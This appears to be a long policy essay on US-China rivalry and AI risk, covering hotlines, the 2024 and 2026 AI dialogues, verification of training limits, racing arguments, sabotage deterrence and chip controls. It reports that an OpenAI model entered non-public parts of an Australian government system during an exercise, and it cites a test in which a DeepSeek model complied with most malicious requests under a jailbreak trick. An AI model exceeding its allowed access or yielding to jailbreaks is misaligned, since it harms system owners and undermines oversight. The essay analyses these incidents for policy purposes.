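On 5 August 2022, three days after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi landed in Taiwan, Beijing cancelled planned talks between senior commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, illegal drugs and other crime. Beijing was punishing Washington, which made sense only if Washington valued the talks. Hostility can therefore end cooperation that both governments still find useful, because one can withdraw from it to punish the other.

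In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contact in November 2023, after a gap of 15 months. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. None ended in a collision. The gap in military contact left both countries more exposed to an accident, but it led to no disaster.

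Restoring a channel doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing who would talk to them. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that the US-China hotline had rung for hours in an empty room the few times Americans had tried it. Chinese officers may be unwilling to speak before the Communist Party's leaders have decided what to say, and friendlier relations would not necessarily change that.

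The two militaries agreed on rules for crisis communication in 2015, but Beijing cut off the talks in 2022. In September 2026 they agreed to conclude a new memorandum on the subject "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The memorandum is not one of the eight numbered results, but if both sides keep answering each other during disputes, it may matter more than most of them in a crisis over Taiwan.

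The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 has done lasting damage to cooperation on disease. A WHO team visited Wuhan in early 2021, but that July China rejected the WHO's plan for further investigation, which included laboratory audits. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that China had still not provided hundreds of early virus sequences, detailed information about animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or records of laboratory safety. The group thought the evidence favoured a natural origin but could not rule out a laboratory leak.

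The answer matters because the two explanations call for different precautions. If the virus came from the wildlife trade, governments should watch animal markets more closely; if it leaked from a laboratory, they should tighten laboratory safety. They could do both without knowing the answer, but the dispute makes it harder for them to cooperate on either. Trump cited the WHO's handling of the pandemic when he ordered the United States to leave the organisation, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

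It is harder to show that hostility made the original outbreak worse. Reuters reported in 2020 that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14 over the previous few years. The cuts removed an American epidemiologist who had worked inside China's disease-control agency until July 2019. Had she still been there, she might have heard about the new disease sooner. But the CDC attributed the cuts to China's growing expertise, and local officials in Wuhan were playing down the outbreak even to people in China. An earlier warning would have helped only if governments had acted on it, and the American government made poor use of the weeks it had.

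H7N9 bird flu offers a closer comparison, because the virus was the same before and after relations worsened. In 2013, Chinese scientists published its genetic sequence on the day they reported the first human cases, and American laboratories had a sample within two weeks. In August 2018, *The New York Times* reported that the Chinese government had been withholding newer samples, which researchers need to prepare vaccines, for more than a year. Relations had worsened since 2013, but the withholding began before the first tariffs of the trade war, so the trade war can't be the whole explanation.

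**Science.** Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed an agreement on science and technology in January 1979, and for decades their successors renewed it every five years. One joint project, a study of nearly 250,000 Chinese women in the 1990s, showed that folic acid pills prevent serious birth defects. By 2023 many members of Congress thought the agreement helped China's military. Biden's administration extended it twice, by six months each time, then let it lapse in August 2024.

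The two governments revived it that December in a narrower form. It now covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. The exclusion makes it harder for either country to obtain military technology under the pretext of scientific research, which was its purpose, but it also removes one possible channel for joint work on AI safety. Whether the change made a catastrophe more likely depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

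### The AI talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. The discussion moved from AI risks to politics and trade. Hostility may partly explain that shift, since American technology controls were one of Beijing's main complaints, but a better choice of delegates might have helped even without better relations.

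On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and their governments published matching accounts of the commitment. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it was not a formal agreement and that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought that letting software launch nuclear weapons was a bad idea, and the diplomats negotiated when and where to say so.

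A statement like that can still be useful, because a Chinese or American general who wanted to automate part of the launch process would have to contradict his president's public promise. But the statement gives neither country a way to check whether the other is keeping its word.

The Geneva dialogue then lapsed, seemingly more because the new Trump administration worried little about AI's dangers than because of hostility. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue. He recalled that the team took a far more "laissez-faire" view of AI and did not seem very interested.

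### The dialogue and incident channel of 2026

The administration's view changed after Anthropic announced Mythos. The model alarmed officials in both Washington and Beijing, who discussed reviving the talks even before Trump's visit in May. Alarm did more than friendly relations to bring about cooperation, as it had with the hotline in 1963. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that on 19 May a Chinese spokesman confirmed the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments.

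The first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman who listed progress on tariffs, investment and other trade matters. He mentioned the AI dialogue separately and gave no results from it. The public record does not show that either country changed anything because of the session.

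The summit later that month produced the clearest text so far. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two commitments on AI, neither of which limits what anyone may build. The first is a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange in November, and the second is a channel for the governments to communicate about AI incidents.

Bessent described a fuller agenda in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also said they would alert each other directly to serious incidents. China's summary of the September agreement did not mention the testing work, so that part may have been an American hope rather than a joint plan.

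EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments should report or what they should do after an alert. By 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for that month's exchange. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit three days later, as AsiaOne reported it, mentioned no results from such an exchange.

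The 1963 hotline agreement was far more specific. An annex set out the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio link through Tangier, the teleprinters each side would supply and how the two governments would share the costs. The AI channel may have similar details that neither government has published. If it doesn't, officials would have to work them out during an emergency.

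An incident in June 2026 shows why the threshold for an alert matters. During an internal exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. If a model had entered a Chinese health database instead, Washington might have considered it a company's mistake, too small to report, while Beijing might have discovered the intrusion itself and taken it for an American cyberattack. EconoTimes cites a similar warning from Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, either government could misread a technical failure as an attack.

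An alert would also help only if its recipient believed it. A government planning a cyberattack could falsely report an accident to gain time, and a government that feared this might ignore a true warning. Hostility makes both problems worse, though the two governments could reduce them by agreeing in advance on what evidence an alert should include.

Trump's position limits how far the talks are likely to go. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. Earlier that month Bessent said "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026). After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good, but he announced none that would slow American companies. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*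 (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because they value AI for competition.

### The Shenzhen understandings

In his CNBC interview, Bessent first said the November understanding on military AI was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first promise is much broader. For example, if a ship's defences shot down an incoming missile without waiting for a person, that would break the first promise but probably not the second.

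"Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by software is involved in the decision, but may not control it. American military policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't rule out weapons that select their own targets. The understanding may therefore require nothing new of the United States. The official Chinese report of the meeting lists no such agreement, so it is unclear whether Beijing thinks it has promised anything.

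Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November. The White House published it as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) and Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), so here there is an agreed document rather than one official's recollection. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but they did not mention AI.

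They set no date for the dialogue either, and announced no talks on reducing their arsenals. Beijing has long refused such three-way talks because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The sentence about nuclear war has been followed by both cooperation and war. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces it to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. Two years later, the two leaders welcomed an agreement to open nuclear risk reduction centres in both capitals and signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. But the leaders of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated the sentence on 3 January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine 52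 days later. The sentence seems to have mattered when the governments were already prepared to take further steps.

None of the AI texts is a treaty, and none sets penalties or provides for inspections. The next American president could abandon them as easily as Trump's team let the Geneva talks lapse. Like the hotline, they could help the two governments avoid a misunderstanding, but they don't require either one to give up anything dangerous, as the test ban did.

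### How much the talks should attempt

Experts disagree about whether the dialogue should aim for more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would probably put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes a crisis-management system with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and military escalation.

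MacCarthy and Schonander think both ideas are too ambitious for now. They want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either country's precautions depending on the other's. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this a "parallel" approach. It requires little trust, because a country that adopts a good safety test benefits from it whether or not its rival does the same.

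The Cold War offers a precedent. In the early 1960s American engineers developed coded locks that stop people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In 1962 a Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, so they gained by helping their enemy prevent one.

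Sharing safety methods works less well when precautions slow development. In the race models, that delay is why a country skips precautions, and learning about a better test doesn't remove the incentive. When Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sharing safety methods would not have addressed that worry, but an agreement that Chinese companies would slow down too might have, if Americans could verify that they were complying.

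### What verification would require

Verification means finding out whether the other side is keeping its promise without having to take its word for it. The difficulty varies a great deal with the promise:

| Promise | What a rival would need to check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents | Whether any went unreported | An incident may leave no trace outside one company |
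| Keep humans in control of nuclear launches | Launch software and procedures | Inspectors could learn how to disable the system |
| Test models before release | The tests and the models | Developers could show inspectors a different model |
| Train no model above an agreed size | The number of advanced chips and what they are computing | Secret data centres, and commercial and military secrets |

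A limit on the size of AI training runs may be the easiest serious restriction to verify, because training the largest models takes many specialised chips. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could then compare the records from a sample of chips with the developer's account of the training.

A small sample of chips could be enough. If a country declared a million chips and secretly used 10,000 of them for a banned training run, each chip that inspectors picked at random would have a 99% chance of not having been used in the run. The chance that none of 300 chips had been used in it would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so inspectors would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that had.

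That calculation assumes nobody can tamper with the records, and preventing tampering would require new hardware or careful changes to existing chips. It also covers only chips the country has declared. To find undeclared chips, inspectors would need to track chips from the factory to the data centre. This is easier when a few companies supply everyone, but China is building its own chip industry, partly in response to American export controls. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model would also need fewer chips, so the agreed limit would have to keep falling.

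The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained in 2020 why governments so rarely agree to limit weapons even when both would gain. Inspections have to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that they help the other side win a war. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both conditions. A Chinese inspector who could confirm what an American data centre was computing might also learn how to copy the AI model or sabotage the building.

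Hostility makes that problem worse, because a government that distrusts its rival wants more intrusive inspections of the rival's data centres and is less willing to allow them in its own. The 1963 quarrel over whether to have three inspections or seven had the same cause. So hostility probably harms agreements to restrict AI development much more than it harms hotlines and exchanges of safety methods. It could add a lot to the risk of catastrophe if safety requires such restrictions, but very little if companies can make AI safe without them.

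Better technology could make verification less intrusive, but it would not be enough by itself. Monitoring stations around the world can now detect all but very small underground nuclear tests, which largely solves the problem that kept negotiators from banning underground tests in 1963. In 1996 the United States and China both signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but neither has ratified it.

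## Arguments that competition lowers the risk

If limits on AI are too hard to verify, the United States might be safer trying to stay ahead of China than relying on an agreement. Other writers think rivalry could make the world safer no matter which country is ahead, because rivals might frighten each other into restraint or build better defences.

### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for staying ahead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI to take over AI research and then improve very quickly. Developers might then need to stop for six months to make sure they could still control their systems, or move much of their computing power from making AI smarter to making it safe. A country could do that with a two-year lead, but probably wouldn't risk it if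 its lead were only two months.

In the basic race model, a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions, which supports Aschenbrenner's argument. He also distrusts AI treaties, because he thinks a few months of secret work might be decisive. He compares such a treaty to one that abolished nuclear weapons, under which a country that secretly built a few warheads could dominate the other. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each would still have thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few more would gain little.

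He therefore argues that the United States should win first and negotiate afterwards. Once China's leaders saw that they had lost, the United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China's leaders would accept safety rules and limits on who could build it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept his assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes his plan extremely dangerous. If an American system could soon disarm China, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid that danger in only three situations:

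- China doesn't realise what superintelligence could do. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- The United States hides how close it is. This would be very hard, because a rival could watch its data centres, energy use and supply chains.
- China thinks it can still win. But then the race is close, and the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

The long lead that gives American developers time to be careful could therefore also give China its strongest reason to attack. Aschenbrenner writes that the incentives for first strikes will at first be "tremendous", and he hopes that offering China a deal would prevent a last-ditch attack. But China would have little reason to trust such a deal, because of the commitment problem Fearon described.

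Nuclear retaliation still makes a sudden attack unlikely, so this objection doesn't defeat the plan. Theft of AI models may be a more practical problem. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a five-level security scale on which only level five protects a company from the most determined governments. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three. If China could copy the best American model, the United States could lose its lead almost immediately.

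Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning narrowly would be worth much. An AI system might be able to defeat a rival whose AI was fifteen steps behind, but not one whose AI was a single step behind. They show how such doubts change the case for racing with a simple set of payoffs to one state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

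With the original numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because victory might not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in the revised table, racing and holding back are equally good for a state if its rival holds back, and racing is better if its rival races. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect cooperation to bring extra benefits, which would make holding back the better choice when the rival does the same, and they warn readers not to take the exact numbers seriously.

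In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better when p is above one in nine, so even weak verification might be enough to make it the better choice. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, p would have to be above a half.

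Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing makes sense. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An agreement would change their minds only if it reduced the 20% to less than 10%. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about what China would do if the United States held back.

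### Whether the leader would slow down

Aschenbrenner's plan also requires the leader to use its lead to slow down for safety. The United States expanded its nuclear stockpile more than tenfold between 1946 and 1949, even though it had a monopoly from 1945 to 1949. It also kept building missiles after learning in 1961 that it was far ahead of the Soviet Union. These precedents are discouraging, but they are imperfect because a more capable AI might escape its owner's control, unlike an extra missile.

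The current US government may not want to slow down either. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would care about a safety regime, but the Trump administration has pursued "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its designers intended. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. For example, the government loosened export controls, which was not the security response Aschenbrenner had expected.

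Some companies have been more willing to slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2026. But the American companies are also racing each other, so a company that is a year ahead of its closest Chinese competitor and a month ahead of its closest American one can pause for only about a month. A government rule that slowed all the American companies could let them use the whole year. A long lead would also weaken the usual objection to such a rule, which is that China would win.

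The lead is probably too short for that now. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) estimated that American models were at least several months ahead. A lead of several months is closer to Aschenbrenner's dangerous case than to his safe one. The paper argued that better policies could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months.

Trying to extend the American lead could also make China race harder. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner's account of the danger helps to create it, because governments that see AI as a fight for national survival will act accordingly. The worry is reasonable, since Aschenbrenner writes that the free world "must prevail", but China's leaders would probably notice a large American lead whatever Americans wrote about it.

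### Chip controls and distillation

The United States has tried to keep its lead mainly through export controls. These controls could also reduce the number of serious competitors, and a race with fewer competitors is generally safer in the basic model.

The controls have changed repeatedly. The October 2022 rules covered chips that were both powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. Washington restricted those versions too a year later. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but reversed the decision within months. That December Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

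Chinese companies found ways around the rules. According to Anthropic, American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models in Southeast Asia on chips they couldn't import.

The November 2026 rule targets the second method. It requires a licence for shipments to five more countries, though Morrison Foerster notes that many sales to American-owned companies there are exempt. The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to make advanced chips for designers that Washington hasn't approved. Without this restriction, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and have them made abroad.

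The strongest evidence that the controls slow China is its shortage of computing power. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei's chips would provide 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies have also named the shortage as one of their main problems. Anthropic competes with those companies and benefits from the controls, but the executives had little reason to exaggerate their own weakness.

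In 2024 Aschenbrenner was less sure that chips would hold China back. He thought Huawei's best AI chip was only two to three times worse than Nvidia's in performance per dollar, and that China could make up for it by building power stations faster. So far, how many chips China can make has mattered more than he expected.

It is harder to tell how much a shortage of chips holds back Chinese models. Anthropic's May paper attributed most of the historical improvement in AI to more computing power. But in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent progress had come mainly from better algorithms. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments. The controls may therefore work mainly by limiting how many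 experiments Chinese researchers can run.

US export controls may spur China to develop its own chip industry. Anthropic notes that Beijing's Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip fund both began years before the controls. That shows China would have tried to make its own chips anyway, but not that it would have tried as hard. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying even Nvidia's H20, which suggests that Beijing had come to see dependence on American chips as a danger.

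The effort has produced usable chips. In December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. But running a finished model is easier than training a new one, and China still can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. For now, the controls seem to slow China more than they help it. That could change in the 2030s if Chinese factories catch up, and Washington would then have lost its influence over the chip supply.

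**Distillation.** Chinese companies can also learn from American models through distillation, without having the chips that trained them. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have used thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation.

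Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, and Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several factors. If the official is right, American companies lose part of their lead whenever they release a better model, and chip controls alone can't prevent that.

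The case for having fewer competitors is stronger if those that fall behind are less careful than the leaders. Anthropic cites a US government test in which an older DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

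But the controls also make relations worse. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, to the United States a day after Washington tightened the controls. The controls could also raise the risk of war, because China would lose less from a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories if it couldn't buy their best chips anyway. Aschenbrenner himself compares Taiwan to Berlin in 1960, if Berlin had held most of the world's uranium. The controls probably give American developers more time, but that lowers the risk of catastrophe only if they use the time to be more careful.

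### Authoritarian lock-in

Some people would accept a more dangerous AI race because they fear what China would do if it won. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a coup. Aschenbrenner argues that a dictator with superintelligence could replace them with millions of perfectly obedient robots and use other AI systems to watch every citizen for signs of disloyalty. Unlike past dictatorships, this one might last forever, and if it also ruled the world, it would be an existential catastrophe.

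China already censors speech and uses mass surveillance, most severely against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. It is reasonable to fear what its government would do with much better tools. A softer American policy that helped China win could therefore increase the risk of permanent tyranny, even if it reduced the risk of war.

But an American victory could also end in tyranny. Katzke and Futerman point out that if superintelligence gave the United States a decisive advantage over other countries, it would give the few people who controlled it a similar advantage over other Americans. A company's chief executive, a general or a president might then be able to seize power. A race would make this more likely because the government would build the system quickly and in secret, with little oversight from Congress or the courts.

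Aschenbrenner's own defence of democracy supports this objection. He says he believes in freedom because free societies can experiment and correct their mistakes, not because he knows the right values. A single government with unchallenged power would lose much of that ability. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) raises a similar worry about companies and opposes safety measures that would reduce competition among AI providers or restrict advanced AI to a select few.

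A dominant China may be more likely than a dominant United States to impose permanent tyranny, because American presidents face elections and independent courts and Xi does not. Racing to keep China from becoming dominant could still raise the total risk. Suppose the probability of tyranny is 50% if China becomes dominant and 20% if the United States does. If a softer policy gave each country a 10% chance of becoming dominant, the total risk would be 7% (0.1 × 50% + 0.1 × 20%). If racing cut China's chance to 5% but raised the American chance to 50%, the total risk would be 12.5% (0.05 × 50% + 0.5 × 20%).

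In this example, racing makes permanent tyranny more likely even though American dominance is much less dangerous than Chinese dominance. Racing would be safer only if the softer policy gave China more than a 21% chance of becoming dominant. The lock-in argument is therefore strongest if China is likely to win unless America races, but the evidence that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first is weak. The argument still gives Washington a good reason to stop China from stealing America's most powerful models, which it could do without racing.

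### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes that neither the US nor China should win the race to superintelligence. Each would threaten to sabotage any project by the other that came close, first through covert action and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after *mutual assured destruction*, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. If it worked, fear of the rival would slow AI development instead of speeding it up.

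The threats differ from nuclear ones at every step:

| Step | Nuclear deterrence | Threats against AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to superintelligence |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Why it would work | Hidden submarines survive to retaliate | Attackers find and disable the right computers |
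| What the offender loses | Its cities | A project, and perhaps some time |
| What could upset the balance | A way to destroy or stop the retaliating missiles | Better security, or AI that needs fewer chips |

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that a data centre training a superintelligence might look much like one training a better chatbot, whereas a nuclear explosion is hard to miss. They doubted that governments could see enough of a rival's progress to know when to act, or be confident that sabotage would stop it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. In particular, both sides would need a clear red line, set early enough for them to respond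 in time.

Setting a red line early would require governments to threaten projects that were still far from dangerous, but if they set it later, they might not act in time if AI starts improving itself within weeks.

Sabotage has a mixed record. The computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and soon had more than before. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq moved to a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme. An AI project might recover more easily if its owner kept copies of the model elsewhere.

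Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the threats could become more dangerous over time. Countries would protect their data centres better, perhaps by using AI to fix security flaws, until cyberattacks and covert sabotage no longer worked. Missiles would then be the only credible threat, and a government might fire them at a nuclear-armed rival that it wrongly believed was hiding a superintelligence project. Better algorithms and chips would also eventually let developers make progress without huge data centres, leaving attackers with no obvious target.

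The threats could also fail because one side didn't believe them. Leaders who thought superintelligence was science fiction wouldn't expect anyone to start a war over it, and might carry on developing AI until someone did. To reduce such misunderstandings, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments build data centres away from cities and agree on how they would escalate. But governments that could agree on these measures might also agree on limits and inspections.

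Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence altogether, because they think it could buy time for safety research. They can't say whether it would make nuclear escalation more or less likely than an open race would. That seems right. Threats of sabotage might be useful in an emergency, if one country were about to build something that could overpower everyone else, but as a permanent arrangement they would require two hostile governments to judge each other's secret research correctly for years.

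### Different mistakes and better defences

Clare suggested that rivals who distrust each other are less likely to make the same mistake. Whether that makes the world safer depends on how far the damage from a mistake spreads.

Suppose any policy has a 10% chance of being disastrous. If the United States and China follow the same policy, it has a 10% chance of ruining both. If they choose different policies and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. Having different policies helps with dangers that each country suffers separately, such as a bad plan for feeding people after a volcanic winter, because the country that got it right could help the other recover.

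But if one country's mistake would ruin both, two independent policies are more dangerous than one, because the chance that at least one fails is 19%. An escaped superintelligence or a highly contagious engineered virus would be this kind of danger, and both are among the risks that most worry writers on existential risk. Both countries would do better to follow the safer policy on such risks than to try different ones.

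Countries can also make different choices without being enemies. West Germany and Britain allowed the sale of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States was allied with both countries, but Frances Kelsey of its Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety, which spared thousands of American families.

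There is better evidence that rivalry leads governments to invest in defences. In 1951, during the Korean War, the American epidemiologist Alexander Langmuir used fear of a biological attack to win support for the Epidemic Intelligence Service, whose officers investigate outbreaks and later worked on polio, smallpox and Ebola. Without the Cold War, Congress might have taken much longer to pay for such a service.

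AI can also strengthen defences. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, after getting access to its Mythos model, fixed more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025. But one Chinese security analyst compared the model to a machine gun facing people who were still sharpening their swords. One country's defensive programme can therefore frighten the other into building weapons.

Defensive research can cause accidents and crimes too. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though a later scientific review found that tests on the anthrax alone couldn't prove where it came from. Rivalry probably produces some useful defences, but governments can also pay for disease surveillance and secure software without an enemy.

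### Whether friendship spreads dangerous know-how

Friendly governments share technology, some of it dangerous. In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China build nuclear weapons and promised it a sample bomb. As relations worsened, Moscow withheld the bomb in 1959 and called its experts home the following year. China still tested a bomb in 1964, but it would probably have done so sooner if the friendship had lasted. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and for which the United States had supplied heavy water.

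American companies also helped China in the 1990s, when relations were calmer. After a Chinese rocket carrying an American satellite crashed in 1996, engineers from Loral and Hughes helped investigate the failure. The US government later accused both companies of passing on knowledge that could improve China's missiles, and they paid millions of dollars to settle. Closer relations today could give China better chips, or more contact with the researchers who know how to train the best AI models.

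But rivalry between great powers can spread dangerous knowledge to other countries. In the 1980s the United States kept giving aid to Pakistan, whose help it needed against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, despite evidence that Pakistan was developing nuclear weapons. China, which saw India as a rival, helped Pakistan's weapons programme directly. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan later sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

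Hostility can even send knowledge to the rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the US military during the Second World War. In 1950, as Americans grew more afraid of communism, the government revoked his security clearance, then kept him under surveillance for five years. It deported him in 1955 to China, where he took charge of developing missiles. In October 1966 China launched one of these missiles with a live nuclear warhead, which exploded over a test site in the country's western desert.

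## What détente changed after 1972

In February 1972, a little over five years after that test, Richard Nixon flew to Beijing. In May he went to Moscow and signed the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles. If hostility between great powers raises the risk of catastrophe, easing it in the 1970s should have made the world safer. Some dangers did shrink, but others hardly changed, and a few of the worst grew while relations were at their best.

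### The opening to China

Fear of the Soviet Union was the main reason Washington and Beijing came together. Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969. That August, according to the State Department's record, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites. China's leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing in October. Mao had good reason to stop treating both superpowers as enemies, and Nixon wanted help getting out of Vietnam and a way to pressure Moscow.

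Nixon's visit ended with the *Joint Communique between the United States and China* (1972), better known as the Shanghai Communiqué. Much of it set out the two governments' separate views on Vietnam, Korea, Kashmir and Taiwan. China called Taiwan a province and its "liberation" an internal affair. The United States acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintained there was one China, and said it did not challenge that position. It wanted a peaceful settlement and promised to withdraw its forces from the island eventually, reducing them "as the tension in the area diminishes".

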